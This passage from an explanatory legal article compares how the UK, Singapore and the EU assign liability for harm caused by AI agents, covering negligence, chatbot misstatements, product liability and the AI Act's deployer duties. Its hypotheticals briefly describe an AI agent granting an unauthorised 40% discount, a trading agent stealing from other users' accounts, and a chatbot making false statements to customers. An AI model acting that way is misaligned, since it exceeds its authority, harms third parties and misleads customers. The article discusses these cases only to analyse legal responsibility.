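Victims who cannot rely on a non-delegable duty or a contract will usually have to prove negligence. Under the statement, professionals such as accountants and lawyers are likely to breach their duty if they fail to oversee an AI system's output or use the system without checking that it suits the task, according to A&O Shearman. They must also understand the system well enough to use it for clients.

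Professionals may also be negligent if they do not use AI, as in the statement's example of a radiologist who ignores a system that is good at finding tumours. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) observes that this may conflict with the demand for human oversight, since a doctor who is worse at the task than the software might overrule it when it is right. The firm thinks a court would still ask whether a responsible body of doctors would support the decision, and advises doctors to record why they used a tool, what they asked it and why they agreed with the answer.

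Under an established English principle, a court may view a claimant's evidence generously if the defendant's breach of duty made the facts hard to prove. The statement suggests applying this principle where a developer should have made sure that a system recorded its inputs, or where a professional should have written down why an output was reliable. If courts treated deployers the same way, a business would gain less by keeping no logs. The incentive to keep records would still be weaker than under § 831 of the German Civil Code, because the claimant must first show that the defendant should have kept them.

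The statement reaches a similar result to AB 316 by comparing autonomous AI with a child. An adult who carelessly leaves matches within a child's reach is usually still liable for the fire if the child strikes one. Likewise, a deployer should not escape liability simply because its AI agent chose the harmful step. Burges Salmon adds that developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm that AI causes autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable.

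The drafters were more cautious about very autonomous systems. According to A&O Shearman, they think courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for such systems without developing the law further. The firm was surprised by a suggestion that application developers may be more likely to owe a duty of care if they have issued updates to reduce risks. That could discourage updates, much as the contractor rule can discourage clients from keeping control. But the firm expects the greater risk of a claim after a failure to update to outweigh this effect.

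#### What a chatbot tells customers

The statement does not cover how AI makes contracts, so it does not settle whether the furniture manufacturer must honour its AI agent's 40% discount. It does cover false statements, and a business is likely to be responsible for those its chatbot makes to customers if the business presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. This is close to apparent authority, but a court can hold the business responsible without calling the chatbot a legal agent.

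A business is less likely to be responsible for a chatbot's answer if it makes clear that AI generated the answer and nobody reviewed it. The statement gives businesses some reason to warn customers instead of checking answers. Even if a business gives that warning, it may have implied that it developed and tested the chatbot properly.

### Singapore's discussion paper

IMDA's working group agreed that AI agents are not legal persons, then briefly explored whether agency law could make a deployer responsible for an agent's actions because the deployer had authorised them. The group then chose to concentrate on contract and tort. Most members thought the common law could deal with many cases, although victims might struggle to prove what had gone wrong.

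The group disagreed about liability for harm that nobody expected. Suppose a company's trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company might not have foreseen the theft, but it could have foreseen financial losses, for example from bad trades. As Herbosch also argues, foreseeing that type of harm is enough, so the company could still be negligent. Some members went further and argued that everyone now knows AI agents are unpredictable, so companies that use them have accepted the risk. Others worried about new types of harm, for which perhaps nobody would be liable.

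The members also discussed strict liability. Some compared an AI agent's unexpected behaviour to the escaping water in *Rylands v Fletcher*, while others did not want to class AI agents as dangerous things. Under one possible rule, a single company would compensate the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim would not have to work out which of five companies had made the mistake. But the group feared that strict liability might have no clear limits and might make some of those involved less careful.

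The paper suggests that deployers could match human supervision to the risk. Software would monitor routine work and report exceptions, and people would authorise significant decisions. This fits the evidence that people review badly when they must approve everything. The paper does not recommend any particular law, so Singapore has not rejected agency law as a model, but its main official discussion does not depend on agency law.

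### New rules in the European Union

The EU has no general liability rule for businesses that use AI agents. Mishcon de Reya notes that the EU proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made some claims easier to prove, but later dropped it. The more relevant laws now are the new Product Liability Directive, which determines who pays for some kinds of damage, and the AI Act, which regulates how businesses use certain systems.

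The EU's Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers defective AI systems that companies place on the EU market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not prove carelessness. If a defendant refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing that limit.

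Liability under the Directive falls mainly on the manufacturer, which for an AI agent will usually be the vendor. A deployer can count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the system and then puts it into service. Retraining the model for a new purpose might count as substantial modification, but writing ordinary instructions probably would not.

The Directive protects individuals and excludes property used only for business. If the burst pipe had also flooded a neighbour's flat, and a defect in the AI agent had caused the flood, the neighbour could claim for ruined furniture. The shopkeeper could not claim under the Directive for the stock, and PocketOS's customers could not have claimed under it for their booking records. They would have to rely on contract or ordinary tort law, where the rules on helpers and on the deployer's own fault still matter.

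Article 26 of the AI Act imposes duties directly on deployers, but only on those that use "high-risk" systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess whether a person is creditworthy. An AI agent that orders paper cups would normally fall outside the article.

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative.

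These duties cover monitoring, instruction and correction, and do not depend on whether the system resembles an employee or a mandatary. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as their start date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

Article 26 does not itself give an injured person a claim for damages, but a court could treat a breach as evidence that the deployer was careless. For example, a rejected applicant might point out that the only person assigned to oversee the software had received no training.

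### Duties that do not depend on the category

Some duties apply to deployers whichever category, if any, a court would choose for their AI agents.

| What the deployer must do | Which deployers | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Perform its contracts, whether people or software do the work | Those with customers | Contract law |
| Choose, test and oversee the AI agent with reasonable care | Those that owe the injured person a duty of care | Negligence law, or § 823 of the German Civil Code |
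| Avoid misleading customers | Those whose AI agents communicate for them | The law on false statements and, in the US, section 5 of the FTC Act |
| Protect people in their care or employment, even if a vendor supplied the faulty system | Hospitals, schools and employers, among others | Non-delegable duties in English law |
| Avoid discrimination in hiring | Employers | US federal and state discrimination law |
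| Assign trained overseers, monitor the system and keep logs | Users of high-risk systems in the EU, once the duties apply | Article 26 of the AI Act |

A hotel group might use one AI agent to answer guests and another to screen job applicants. The group could be liable if the guest agent made a false promise about a refund. The screening agent would need closer supervision, because US discrimination law already applies to it and the EU classes such systems as high-risk. The group would need separate instructions, tests and logs for each agent, even if both came from the same vendor.
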